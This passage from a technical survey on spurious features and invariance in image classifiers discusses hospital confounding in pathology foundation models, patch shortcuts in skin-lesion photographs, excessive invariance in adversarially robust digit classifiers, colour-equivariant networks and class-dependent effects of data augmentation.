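If an average tile has 30 neighbours with the same type of cancer and 40 from the same centre, for example, R is 0.75. Virchow2 scored 1.2 and the other nine models scored below 1, including Phikon-v2 at 0.74. But a useless model that arranged the tiles at random would score about 1, higher than nine of the ten, because the tiles are divided among the five types of cancer in the same numbers as among the five centres (500, 500, 400, 300 and 300).

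A representation can encode which hospital a tile came from without a classifier using that information, so de Jong and colleagues also examined classification errors. They classified each tile by a vote among its nearest neighbours, then checked which hospitals the neighbours that voted for a wrong class came from. For the two cancer types with tiles from all five hospitals, a fifth of these neighbours should come from the tile's own hospital if the hospital has no influence. The share was higher for all ten models. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest wrong neighbours came from the tile's own hospital.

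This is direct evidence that the hospital can change a classifier's answer, but not that it leads to wrong diagnoses in patients, because the task was to recognise the organ, which a pathologist normally knows already. A vote among neighbours also weights every part of the representation equally, while a trained classifier can learn to give the hospital less weight.

*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) turned the approach into a public benchmark called PathoROB, which covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. It uses a revised index on which 1 means full robustness. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises an earlier version of the study, in which 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877. Models with more training data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.69).

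Kömen and colleagues also tried to correct for differences between centres without changing the models themselves. They combined stain normalisation with batch correction, which is meant to remove systematic differences between centres from the representations. Performance still dropped between centres, probably because hospitals leave traces other than stain colour or because the corrections don't remove stain colour completely. A figure from the study, which appears in HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI*, shows that a classifier could identify the source centre of most tiles from every model's representations.

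Changing the model itself seems more effective. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, fine-tuned ten foundation models to make them less sensitive to scanners and stains. The average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. The gains were largest on the Camelyon tiles:

| Model | Index on Camelyon, original | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
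| Phikon | 0.011 | 0.244 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.019 | 0.702 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.382 | 0.872 |
| UNI2-h | 0.544 | 0.901 |
| Virchow2 | 0.799 | 0.935 |

They also clustered Phikon-v2's representations of these tiles and compared the clusters with the hospitals and tumour labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the original clusters scored 0.46 for hospital and 0.00 for tumour. After fine-tuning, they scored 0.01 and 0.67. The fine-tuning used no images from these five hospitals, so the model had not simply learned to ignore their particular stains.

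Filiot and colleagues, who work at the company Waiv, report no trade-off between robustness and performance. That is broadly true of the averages. The mean score on 63 slide-level tasks, such as grading tumours and predicting survival, rose from 54.9 to 56.6, and all ten models improved. Some individual results fell, however. On a set of tile-level tests, the small model H0-mini did slightly worse after fine-tuning. (The paper's figure of a 43% gain in performance comes from the models' ranks, so it makes the improvement look larger than the scores do.)

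An average index can also hide individual failures. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) measures whether biology or a confounding factor, such as the scanner, dominates each image's representation. The confounding factor dominated for some images in every tile model it evaluated, including those in which biology dominated for the typical image.

### Coloured patches beside harmless moles

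*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) uses 21,654 photographs from ISIC, a public collection of skin images. Of these, 2,282 show cancerous lesions. A colourful patch appears beside the lesion in half of the harmless photographs and in none of the cancerous ones. In training data like this, a classifier can correctly label any photograph with a patch as harmless without using the lesion. A missing patch is informative too, since 19% of the photographs without a patch show cancer, compared with 11% of all photographs.

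These patches are associated with harmless lesions, unlike the surgical ink in the earlier skin-lesion example, which was associated with cancer. The most dangerous error would be to call a cancerous lesion harmless because it has a patch next to it. The data contain no photographs of cancerous lesions with patches, so neither training on the worst group nor measuring worst-group accuracy can address this error.

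A person can mark the patch instead. The result is a mask, a second image with the value 1 at every irrelevant pixel and 0 elsewhere. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) introduced a way to train with such masks in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Their method adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

minimise Σₙ ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) + λ Σₙ ‖mₙ ⊙ ∇f(xₙ)‖².

The gradient ∇f(xₙ) measures how sensitive the network's output is to a tiny change in each pixel of image xₙ. Multiplying it by the mask mₙ, pixel by pixel, keeps only the entries for irrelevant pixels, so the penalty is zero when tiny changes to those pixels don't affect the output.

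Unlike a group label, a mask marks where the spurious cue is and doesn't require any photographs that contradict the correlation. The network can still use colour everywhere else in the image.

### Why small changes aren't enough

The weakness of the gradient penalty is that it checks only tiny changes around the training images, while removing a patch is a large change. Suppose p is the strength of the patch, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully visible), and the network adds

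3p² − 2p³

to its score for "harmless". The slope of this curve is 6p(1 − p), which is zero at both p = 0 and p = 1. All the training photographs lie at one of these two points, so the penalty is zero. But the patch still raises the score by a full point, because the curve climbs between them.

One can prevent this by smoothing the network, for instance with a strong penalty on the size of its parameters, so that its output bends less between training images. Heo and colleagues prove for a simplified model that the gradient penalty needs strong smoothing to work beyond the training images. However, smoothing also makes the network less sensitive to the lesion.

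They replace the gradient penalty with actual changes to the marked pixels:

minimise Σₙ [ ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) + α max over ε of ℓ(f(xₙ + ε ⊙ mₙ), yₙ) ],

where no pixel changes by more than a limit κ, and α sets the weight of the second term. This is the same worst-case principle as in AdvMix, with a mask in place of a generator. In the example above, a large enough change takes the patch from p = 1 towards p = 0 while the label stays "harmless", so the network's reliance on the patch raises the loss.

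Heo and colleagues prove that, in the simplified model, the remaining effect of the irrelevant feature is at most proportional to C. C is the largest distance between any value of that feature and the nearest value at which the trained model has a low loss. If training covers every possible value, C is zero and smoothing is unnecessary.

The maximum is hard to compute, so they tried three approximations: random noise in the marked pixels, a gradient search for the worst change, and interval bound propagation.

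These methods work poorly when many irrelevant pixels carry the same information. Suppose D irrelevant features each equal the correct answer, and training adds random noise of variance 1 to each. One relevant feature also gives the answer, with noise of variance 1/K. The best linear model gives the relevant feature a weight of K/(K + D). With K = 10, this weight is 91% for one irrelevant feature but only 9% for a hundred, because the added noise averages out over the hundred.

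Heo and colleagues therefore also combined perturbation with the gradient penalty. They tested this on images with a handwritten digit in one half and a simple decoy that revealed the label in the other. Worst-group accuracy was 46.2% with the gradient penalty alone, 51.4% with the worst-case perturbation search alone and 95.8% with both.

### Results on skin photographs

The differences were much smaller on skin photographs. The table gives averages over three runs. The last column can be lower than the other three because the worst group differed between runs.

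| Training method | Harmless, no patch | Harmless, with patch | Cancerous | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% | 55.9% ± 2.3 |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1% | 99.0% | 63.2% | 60.2% ± 7.4 |
| Random noise in the mask | 62.3% | 97.8% | 71.0% | 55.2% ± 6.6 |
| Worst-case search | 65.4% | 99.0% | 71.7% | 64.4% ± 4.3 |
| Interval bounds | 68.4% | 98.5% | 67.7% | 64.2% ± 1.2 |
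| Worst-case search and gradient penalty | 69.6% | 98.8% | 70.4% | 67.5% ± 1.1 |

The combined method raised worst-group accuracy by 11.6 points but took seven times as long to train as ERM. It also missed about 30% of the cancers, compared with 20% for ERM. On photographs without a patch, the average of the accuracies for harmless and cancerous lesions was 67.8% for ERM and 70.0% for the combined method. Most of the gain therefore came from classifying lesions without a patch as harmless more often, rather than from telling the lesions apart better. A missed cancer usually does more harm than a false alarm, so a clinic might prefer the ERM classifier's balance of errors despite its lower worst-group accuracy.

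Accuracy on photographs with patches stayed near 99%, possibly because the networks still used the patches. These photographs also consistently show the lesion at a smaller scale, which Heo and colleagues think may make them easier to classify. To distinguish between these explanations, they painted over the patches with an average colour. Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for the worst-case search and from 98.5% to 81.6% for interval bounds. Both classifiers therefore still depended on the patch, though these figures varied by about 17 points between runs.

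Interval bounds may have done better here because they cover every combination of pixel values within the limit, whereas a search can miss the worst one. Neither method deals with the difference in scale, because the mask marks only the patch.

### Marking the lesion instead

People can label irrelevant pixels only if they know what is irrelevant. In *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity*, Saab, Hooper and colleagues (2022) had people label the disease instead. When a network must outline a melanoma, a mark elsewhere on the skin is little help because it doesn't show which pixels belong to the melanoma.

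Each network's score measures how well it ranked diseased images above healthy ones when the spurious cue no longer helped, with 0.5 being chance. For melanoma, networks trained on yes-or-no labels did worse than chance, while those trained on outlines scored 0.73. The same pattern appeared in X-rays of collapsed lungs, where the spurious cue was the chest tube that doctors insert as treatment. Scores rose from 0.46 with yes-or-no labels to 0.72 with boxes around the collapsed area and 0.82 with exact outlines.

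Drawing each outline takes about a hundred clicks, compared with one for a yes-or-no label. The method works best when the spurious cue barely overlaps the disease. It would help less with ink drawn across a lesion, and not at all with a stain that covers the whole tile.

### When colour is part of the diagnosis

Colour also helps doctors diagnose disease. Pathologists look for abnormally dark nuclei, and dermatologists treat several colours within one mole as a warning sign of melanoma. A classifier trained to ignore all colour could not use either sign.

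Stain colour jitter avoids much of this problem because it changes a whole tile by a small amount and preserves the contrast between nuclei. Gao and colleagues used strengths between 0.05 and 0.1. A much wider range would cover more laboratories, but it could also make a tile of unusually dark nuclei look like ordinary tissue while keeping the label "tumour". As with AdvMix, such a mistake doesn't show up in the training loss, so a pathologist has to judge how large a difference in shade the laboratory alone could cause.

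A mask can mark a coloured patch that lies beside a lesion, but it can't separate skin tone from the lesion's colour, because both occupy the same pixels. A developer who wants a classifier to work equally well on all skin tones must therefore specify changes that alter the skin tone but preserve the signs of disease, and a dermatologist has to check that the labels are still correct for the altered photographs.

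## When a classifier ignores too much

A handwritten 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. A developer who wants a digit classifier to cope with tilted paper might require that rotating an image never change the answer. The classifier would then have to give a 6 and an upside-down 6 the same answer, so it couldn't distinguish sixes from nines. If all ten digits were equally common, its accuracy couldn't go much above 90%.

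A classifier required to ignore even small rotations of every possible image must give a 6 and a 9 the same label. If a 15° turn never changes the answer, neither do twelve in a row, which turn a 6 into a 9. The requirement has to limit the total rotation from a fixed set of images, such as upright digits.

A classifier is excessively invariant if its answer stays the same when the correct answer changes. The opposite error is changing its answer when someone recolours a digit.

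### Different images, identical outputs

Excessive invariance also occurs in networks that nobody has trained to ignore anything. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, demonstrated this with a network that can run backwards. It converts the numbers that make up an image into an equally long list of other numbers, without losing information. The classifier uses only a few of these numbers, one score per class, and ignores the rest. They then made new images in three steps:

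1. Run one image through the network and keep its class scores, z_s.
2. Run a second image through the network and keep its ignored numbers, z_n.
3. Join the two lists and run the network backwards: x = F⁻¹(z_s, z_n).

The network necessarily gives the new image exactly the same probabilities as the first image for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, even though the new image looks like the second one. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to a ResNet18's 30.4%, so it wasn't an unusually poor classifier. An ordinary ResNet-152 can't be run backwards, so the researchers instead adjusted an image in thousands of small steps until its scores nearly matched another image's, and found the same failure.

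Any classifier must give many different images the same scores, because an image contains far more numbers than there are classes. The problem is that the classifier in this experiment ignored information that shows what the object is. The new images are artificial, though, so the experiment doesn't show how often such errors would occur with ordinary photographs.

Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using all the evidence for it. In their example, a classifier must tell apart points on two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10. It can measure each point's distance from the centre using only 99 of the 100 coordinates and still be perfectly accurate, because a single coordinate rarely matters much. But changing only the missing coordinate can move a point from the inner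 sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's prediction.

Digits contain similar redundancy. On MNIST, the first classifier's class scores gave a test error of 0.39%. A second classifier, trained only on the values that the first one ignored, had an error of 0.34%.

To reduce this redundancy, Jacobsen and colleagues trained the network to make the second classifier fail, which pushes information about the label into the scores. The second classifier's error rose to 27.7%, while the main classifier's stayed at 0.38%. Guessing would give an error of about 90%, so the ignored numbers still contained a lot of information about the digit. Even so, swapping these numbers now changed a digit's style but not which digit it was.

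The new loss also reduced reliance on spurious cues. In one experiment, a single pixel at the edge of each training image revealed the label, and the test images lacked this pixel. The network's test error was 57.1% with the usual loss and 34.7% with the new one. When background textures revealed the label instead, the error fell from 73.7% to 60.0%. A network can use such a cue to classify the training images without using the digit, so relying on a spurious cue often means ignoring the core feature.

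### A certificate for the wrong digit

When researchers train or certify a classifier to withstand small pixel changes, they assume that no change within the chosen limit alters the correct label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested this assumption on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020).

For each of 100 test digits, a program searched the training set for the most similar image of a different digit, after small shifts and rotations. It then used that image to alter the original as little as possible. One version could change any pixel completely but was designed to change few of them, and its successful alterations changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. The other could change every pixel, but by at most 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

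Forty people then labelled the images. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

| Alteration | Share of images that people saw as a new digit |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A few pixels, by any amount | 55% |
| All pixels by up to 0.3, by program | 21% |
| All pixels by up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| All pixels by up to 0.4, by program | 37% |
| All pixels by up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

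The next table covers the images where people changed their answer, and shows how often classifiers gave the same new answer. Binary-ABS is a classifier designed to resist pixel changes.

| Classifier | A few pixels | All pixels by up to 0.3 | All pixels by up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Trained against changes of up to 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

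These percentages are rough because each comes from a few dozen images. But for every kind of alteration, all five robust classifiers in the study agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did. Training against larger changes increased the disagreement, and even networks trained against changes of less than 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had reported that robust classifiers were more vulnerable to such alterations.

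One classifier was proven to keep an accuracy of at least 87% on the test set under any changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the program's 100 images with changes of that size, it gave the original label 96% of the time. But judged by the people's labels, its accuracy was 63% on those images (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and only 12% on the images altered by hand. The proof is correct, but it treats the original label as the right answer even when the changed image shows a different digit.

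### Why one limit for all changes fails

This example, simplified from Tramèr and colleagues, shows how such a specification can favour the wrong feature. Two numbers, stroke and brightness, describe each image. The stroke is +0.5 in class A and −0.5 in class B, and its sign defines the class. The brightness is +1 or −1 and is irrelevant to the class, but its sign matches the class in 95% of the collected images. The table gives the accuracy of two classifiers after the worst permitted change, scored against the original labels.

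| Largest change to each number | Uses stroke | Uses brightness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 95% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 95% |

A change of 0.6 can turn a stroke of +0.5 into −0.1, which makes the image a B, but the specification still requires the answer A. Worst-case training with a limit of 0.6 therefore favours the classifier that uses brightness, and one could prove that its accuracy is 95%. A limit of 0.4 avoids this mistake but doesn't make a classifier ignore brightness, because switching brightness from +1 to −1 takes a change of 2.

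No single limit works for both numbers, so each must have its own. If brightness can take either value and the stroke can change by at most 0.4, the stroke classifier scores 100% and the brightness classifier scores 0%.

Tramèr and colleagues tried something similar with real digits by combining pixel changes with small rotations and shifts during training. These networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended network.

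To fix this, a measure of distance would have to place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had it could classify any image by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

Photographs have the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet photograph, then added random noise of the same total size to the original, where it was barely visible. They ran the full experiment only on MNIST because it was the only data set on which networks could resist large pixel changes at the time, so the results don't measure how much this harms photograph classifiers.

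### Sharing shape detectors while keeping the hue

Choosing a specific attribute for a classifier to ignore, such as colour, is safer than limiting all pixel changes equally, but some classes depend on colour. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of monkshood, a flower whose purple-blue colour helps to distinguish it from a snapdragon. Even so, a classifier shouldn't need to learn a petal's shape separately for every colour.

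Equivariance is a way to meet both needs. When a transformation T changes an image x, an equivariant representation Φ changes in a matching, predictable way:

Φ(Tx) = T′Φ(x),

where T′ is the corresponding change to the representation. Invariance is the special case in which T′ does nothing.

Lengyel and colleagues apply this to hue. A filter in a network's first layer has weights for red, green and blue. Their network makes three copies of each filter and rotates the weights by 0°, 120° and 240° around the hue circle, which moves the red weight to green and then to blue. For example, a filter with weights (1, −0.5, −0.5) has rotated copies with weights (−0.5, 1, −0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5, 1).

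| Pixel | First copy | Second copy | Third copy | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (1, 0, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Green (0, 1, 0) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Blue (0, 0, 1) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Changing the hue by 120° reorders the three responses without changing their values. The copies share learned weights, so training on red digits also improves the detectors for green and blue ones. Later layers share their weights in the same way. The network can still tell the colours apart if it keeps all three responses, but keeping only the maximum makes it invariant to hue shifts of 120°.

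To test this, Lengyel and colleagues created 30 classes by combining ten digits with three colours. The 1,514 training images were very unevenly distributed among the classes, while the test set had 250 images of each. The equivariant network scored 91.4% and an ordinary one 71.6%, with the largest gains on rare classes. A network trained on greyscale images scored 24.2%, and one that kept only the maximum scored 29.4%. A network that recognised every digit but guessed the colour would score only 33%.

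In another test, the label was the digit alone, and each digit had a typical hue with an adjustable spread. The equivariant network beat the ordinary one at every spread. But once the hue's standard deviation reached 48°, the network that kept only the maximum did better than the equivariant one, because colour was no longer informative and keeping it wasted network capacity.

The table gives results on photographs. The shifted columns show accuracy averaged over hue shifts around the whole hue circle. The equivariant network here uses shared filters in the first two of its four stages and then combines the hues. Colour jitter randomly changes the colours of the training images.

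| Network | Flowers, original | Flowers, shifted | CIFAR-100, original | CIFAR-100, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 13.4% | 71.3% | 47.0% |
| Colour-invariant (CIConv-W) | 68.7% | 59.0% | 38.8% | 37.1% |
| Equivariant | 68.4% | 33.3% | 72.2% | 62.1% |
| Ordinary with colour jitter | 68.8% | 68.4% | 69.2% | 69.1% |
| Equivariant with colour jitter | 71.7% | 71.4% | 71.4% | 71.3% |

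On average, the colour-invariant network recognised flowers slightly more accurately than the ordinary one, but it could still do worse on species that are distinguished by colour. It was less accurate by 32 points on CIFAR-100 and by 8 on a set of pet photographs. The missing colour may not explain the whole loss, because the network's first layer may remove other information too.

Equivariance alone didn't make the network reliable under all hue shifts. On flowers, its accuracy peaked at shifts of −120°, 0° and 120°, the angles built into its filters. Smaller steps between these angles increase robustness, but each filter then needs more copies, which use up computation and capacity.

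### Better on average, worse for some classes

Average accuracy can also rise while ordinary augmentation makes a classifier worse on some classes. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, studied the random crops that developers routinely use when training on ImageNet. They lowered the smallest permitted crop from the whole image to 8% of it, training 20 ResNet-50s at each setting. Average accuracy rose, but accuracy fell from 68% to 46% for barn spiders and from 62% to 40% for academic gowns. The effect carried over when they reused the networks to classify species in another data set, where accuracy on one species fell from 70% to 30%.

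They tested each ImageNet class separately for evidence against the claim that cropping improves accuracy. At the 99% confidence level, they found such evidence for 2.6% of classes with the ResNet-50, 0.7% with a vision transformer and none with ConvNeXt-Tiny. If cropping had no effect on any class, about 1% of classes would still show such evidence by chance, so only the ResNet-50 result is clear evidence of harm.

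Balestriero and colleagues also prove that augmentation causes errors if it changes what an image's correct label should be but the image keeps its old label. A network that fits all the altered images perfectly must then mislabel some of them, as it would if the training set contained upside-down sixes labelled "6". Such wrong labels can't be the only cause of uneven results, because penalising large parameters, which alters no images, also affected classes unequally.

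Later work found that the original figures overstated the harm. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, although many photographs show several objects or fit several labels. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, repeated the experiment with annotations that list every plausible label. For the 50 classes that had lost the most accuracy, the average drop shrank from 5 percentage points to 1. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and none lost more than 11. The strongest cropping was the best setting for barn spiders under the new annotations.

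Some harm remained. Kirichenko and colleagues sorted the confusions that cropping had increased in the worst-affected classes:

- About 53% were between similar objects, such as frying pans and woks.
- About 21% were between objects that often appear together, such as academic gowns and mortarboards.
- About 16% were between labels that mean almost the same thing, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".
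- About 10% were between unrelated objects, such as bath towels and pillows.

Cropping can make a classifier confuse two classes by making their images look alike. A small piece of a car photograph may show only a wheel but keep the label "car", so the network learns to call wheels cars. The solution is to crop cars less, even though the wheel class is the one that loses accuracy. Balestriero and colleagues had instead stopped cropping the classes that lost accuracy, which made things worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the two approaches.

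| Cropping policy | All classes | 50 harmed classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Mild for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| None for classes that lost accuracy | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Adjusted for the 50 classes that networks wrongly predicted more often | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

The last policy recovered 2.4 points of accuracy on the harmed classes and lowered average accuracy by only 0.1 points. Those classes appear to have been chosen using the same images on which accuracy was measured, so the gain on new images could be smaller.

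Colour jitter similarly raised average ImageNet accuracy by 0.1 points but reduced accuracy on many classes, often by increasing confusion between classes that differ in colour or texture. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports results on five data sets for another training method designed to narrow the gap between the best and worst classes.

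### Attribute, range and classes

A safe specification therefore has to state which attribute can change, how far it can change and for which classes. For an image x with the correct label y, it can take the form

f(t(x)) = y for every t in T_y,

where T_y is the set of changes permitted for class y. For rotation, T_y could include a half-turn for an 8 but not for a 6.

The permitted versions of two classes must not overlap, because a classifier can assign each image only one label. A 6 rotated 90° clockwise looks like a 9 rotated 90° anticlockwise, so if both digits can be rotated by the same amount, the limit must be below 90° in each direction. If nines are rotated by at most 30°, sixes could be rotated by almost 150°. The safe range for one class therefore depends on the ranges of the classes it resembles.

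Separate ranges can also create a new shortcut. If a program recolours only the roses in a set of flower photographs, an unnatural colour becomes evidence for a rose. A developer can avoid this by using the same range for all classes except where the labels require different ones.

The study by Tramèr and colleagues suggests a way to check the ranges before training. People can label the most extreme permitted versions of some images without seeing the original labels. If their labels often differ from the original ones, the range is too wide. Some classes need expert labellers, such as pathologists for changes in stain colour.

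### Learning the amount of invariance from data

Choosing every range by hand takes a lot of work, so some methods try to learn the ranges. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) explains that if the altered images differ too much from real ones, the loss on them becomes a poor estimate of the loss in use, and augmentation can do more harm than good. The paper points to methods that learn suitable alterations for a task, or even for each image. A method that adapts to each image could, in principle, rotate an 8 further than a 6.

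*LieAugmenter* (2025) describes a system that learns transformations jointly with the prediction network. At each step, it draws K random transformations per example and trains the network to respond to them consistently. If the learned transformations form a suitable mathematical group, the error from using K samples instead of the whole group shrinks roughly as 1/√K.

*Data Augmentation* (2026) examines how many transformations are necessary when the correct symmetry is already known. It proves that, for certain standard estimation problems, a small random selection gives the same statistical benefit on average as using every transformation. But if the set of possible models is rich enough, augmentation achieves exact invariance only by averaging over the whole group of transformations. The paper concludes that approximate symmetry may often be the better target. These results concern how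 many transformations it takes to enforce a symmetry and don't help to decide whether rotating a 6 is safe.

*SEIS* (2026) introduces separate scores for how much each layer of a trained network discards a change to the image (invariance) and how much it keeps track of the change (equivariance). In a network that compresses an image and then recovers its spatial detail, geometric augmentation raised the invariance score at the narrowest layer from about 0.09 to 0.18. It also raised the equivariance score in an early layer of the recovery stage from about 0.44 to 0.63. The same augmentation can therefore make one layer ignore a change more and help another represent it.

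A method that learns the permitted changes from the training labels can fail when a spurious attribute always matches the label, as colour does in the earlier example of red circles and green squares. Those labels provide no evidence that recolouring should be permitted, so the method may preserve the dependence on colour that the developer wants to remove.
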